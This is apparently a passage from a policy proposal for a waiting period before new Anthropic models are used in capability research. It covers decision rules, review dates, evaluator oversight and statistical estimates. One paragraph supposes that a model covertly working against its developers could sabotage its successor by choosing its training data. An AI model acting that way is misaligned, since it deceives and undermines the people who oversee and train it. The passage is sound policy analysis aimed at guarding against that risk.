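| Decision rule | Adopt the shortest wait out of 14, 28, 60 and 90 days that would have caught at least 80% of the serious problems in the log. Apply this rule once the log holds 20 problems from at least three models, and keep 14 days until then. If the answer is 60 or 90 days, move to 28 at once and announce within 30 days whether Anthropic will go further alone. |
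| Review date | 30 June 2027 and every six months after that, with an extra review within 30 days of any deliberate breach. The wait continues unless a review changes it. |
| Published report | The evaluator holds the hashes, samples the usage logs and publishes its findings on the review date, whatever they are. Anthropic replies in writing within 14 days. |

A problem counts as serious if Anthropic would have kept the model out of capability research had it known about the problem on the first day. Two reviewers decide this from a written description that doesn't reveal when the problem was discovered. If they knew the date, a reviewer who wanted to keep the wait short could rate late discoveries as minor.

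The frontier is defined by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, as in annawang's proposal, so a company can't avoid the rule by splitting an improvement into many small updates. If two updates in a row each improve the score by 2 points, the second is covered because it is 4 points above the last model that waited.

The definition of barred research includes ordinary work such as writing code to filter training data, which Amodei describes as one of the "mundane and unremarkable" ways AI companies have used models for years. This work still belongs on the list because a model that covertly worked against its developers could do a lot of damage by choosing what its successor learns from. The exemption for safety work also needs monitoring, because many people from capability teams are now moving into it. They know which findings would help their old colleagues, and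 may pass some on without thinking of it as a breach.

The emergency exception from annawang's proposal would fit easily into this protocol. If a harmful model were already causing damage and only the new model could help contain it, the evaluator could release the new model's checkpoint for that purpose alone and report the decision afterwards.

### Trying out the decision rule

For the medians considered earlier, the rule would set a 28-day wait if the median were 10 days, a 60-day wait if it were 30, and a 90-day wait if it were 90. The wait would stay at 14 days only if testers typically found half the problems within about six days.

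With only 20 problems, chance could shift the result in either direction. If the true median is 30 days and the problems are independent, the rule would choose 60 days about 84% of the time, 90 days about 15% of the time, and 28 days or less under 2% of the time. The errors mostly make the wait too long, which seems appropriate for a precaution, although a company may object to the expense of an extra month.

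The rule rewards Anthropic for finding problems early, as it should, but it also rewards the company for testing less thoroughly after day 14. Keeping weekly testing hours constant is meant to prevent this, and the evaluator should check that the later hours are as demanding as the earlier ones.

The clause about going further alone reflects Amodei's position that the law should require everyone to wait longer. The protocol would be easier to reject if it forced Anthropic to adopt 60 days by itself. Under the specimen terms, Anthropic could decline, but it would have to do so publicly, with its own evidence in favour of the longer wait. Legislators could use that evidence whatever the company decided.

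The review date is a compromise too. Each model must be logged for 90 days, so only those whose hashes Anthropic files by 1 April will have complete records by the end of June. The first review will probably cover too few models to justify changing the length of the wait, but it can correct bad definitions. Holding the review after a full year would give better data, but Lifland and colleagues think AI may be able to take over all of a company's AI research in 2027, so the answer might come too late to be useful.

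### What five models could teach

Suppose five models complete the waiting period by the end of 2027, and testers log eight serious problems in each. How much Anthropic can learn from these results depends on what it wants the waiting period to achieve.

Practising a future law is the easiest aim to evaluate. The first wait would show whether staff and evaluators agree on which research is barred, how often somebody needs an exception, and whether the usage logs are good enough to catch a breach. Five waits without a breach would be weak evidence of compliance, because the chance of a breach could still be as high as 45% per wait. Sampling thousands of individual sessions would give better evidence. But Anthropic volunteered for this policy, so its behaviour would be a poor guide to how a company that resented the law would behave, especially if it had good lawyers to look for loopholes.

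The five models could also provide useful evidence about testing time. With 40 problems, an estimate that the wait catches 28% of them would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, or more if problems in the same model tend to be found together. That is precise enough to distinguish a wait that catches a quarter of the problems from one that catches three quarters. The estimate wouldn't show how many disasters the wait had prevented, because Anthropic will probably never know what an undetected problem would have done to the next model.

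The trial can measure how much faster researchers complete tasks with the new model, which is only one part of how the wait affects the pace of AI research. If tasks that take 10 hours with the previous model take 8 with the new one, researchers lose about 2.8 days of work during each wait, as calculated earlier. Timing the tasks is better than asking researchers how much the wait slowed them down, because the developers in METR's study badly misjudged their own speed. But faster tasks don't always mean faster progress, since a team may spend much of its time waiting for chips.

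Data from one company's releases, however many there are, can't show when Anthropic would have reached full automation without the wait, or whether a rival used the two weeks to catch up. Forecasters could somewhat improve their estimates of the delay by replacing one of their assumptions with the measured speeds, but they would still have to guess how quickly AI's research judgement will improve.
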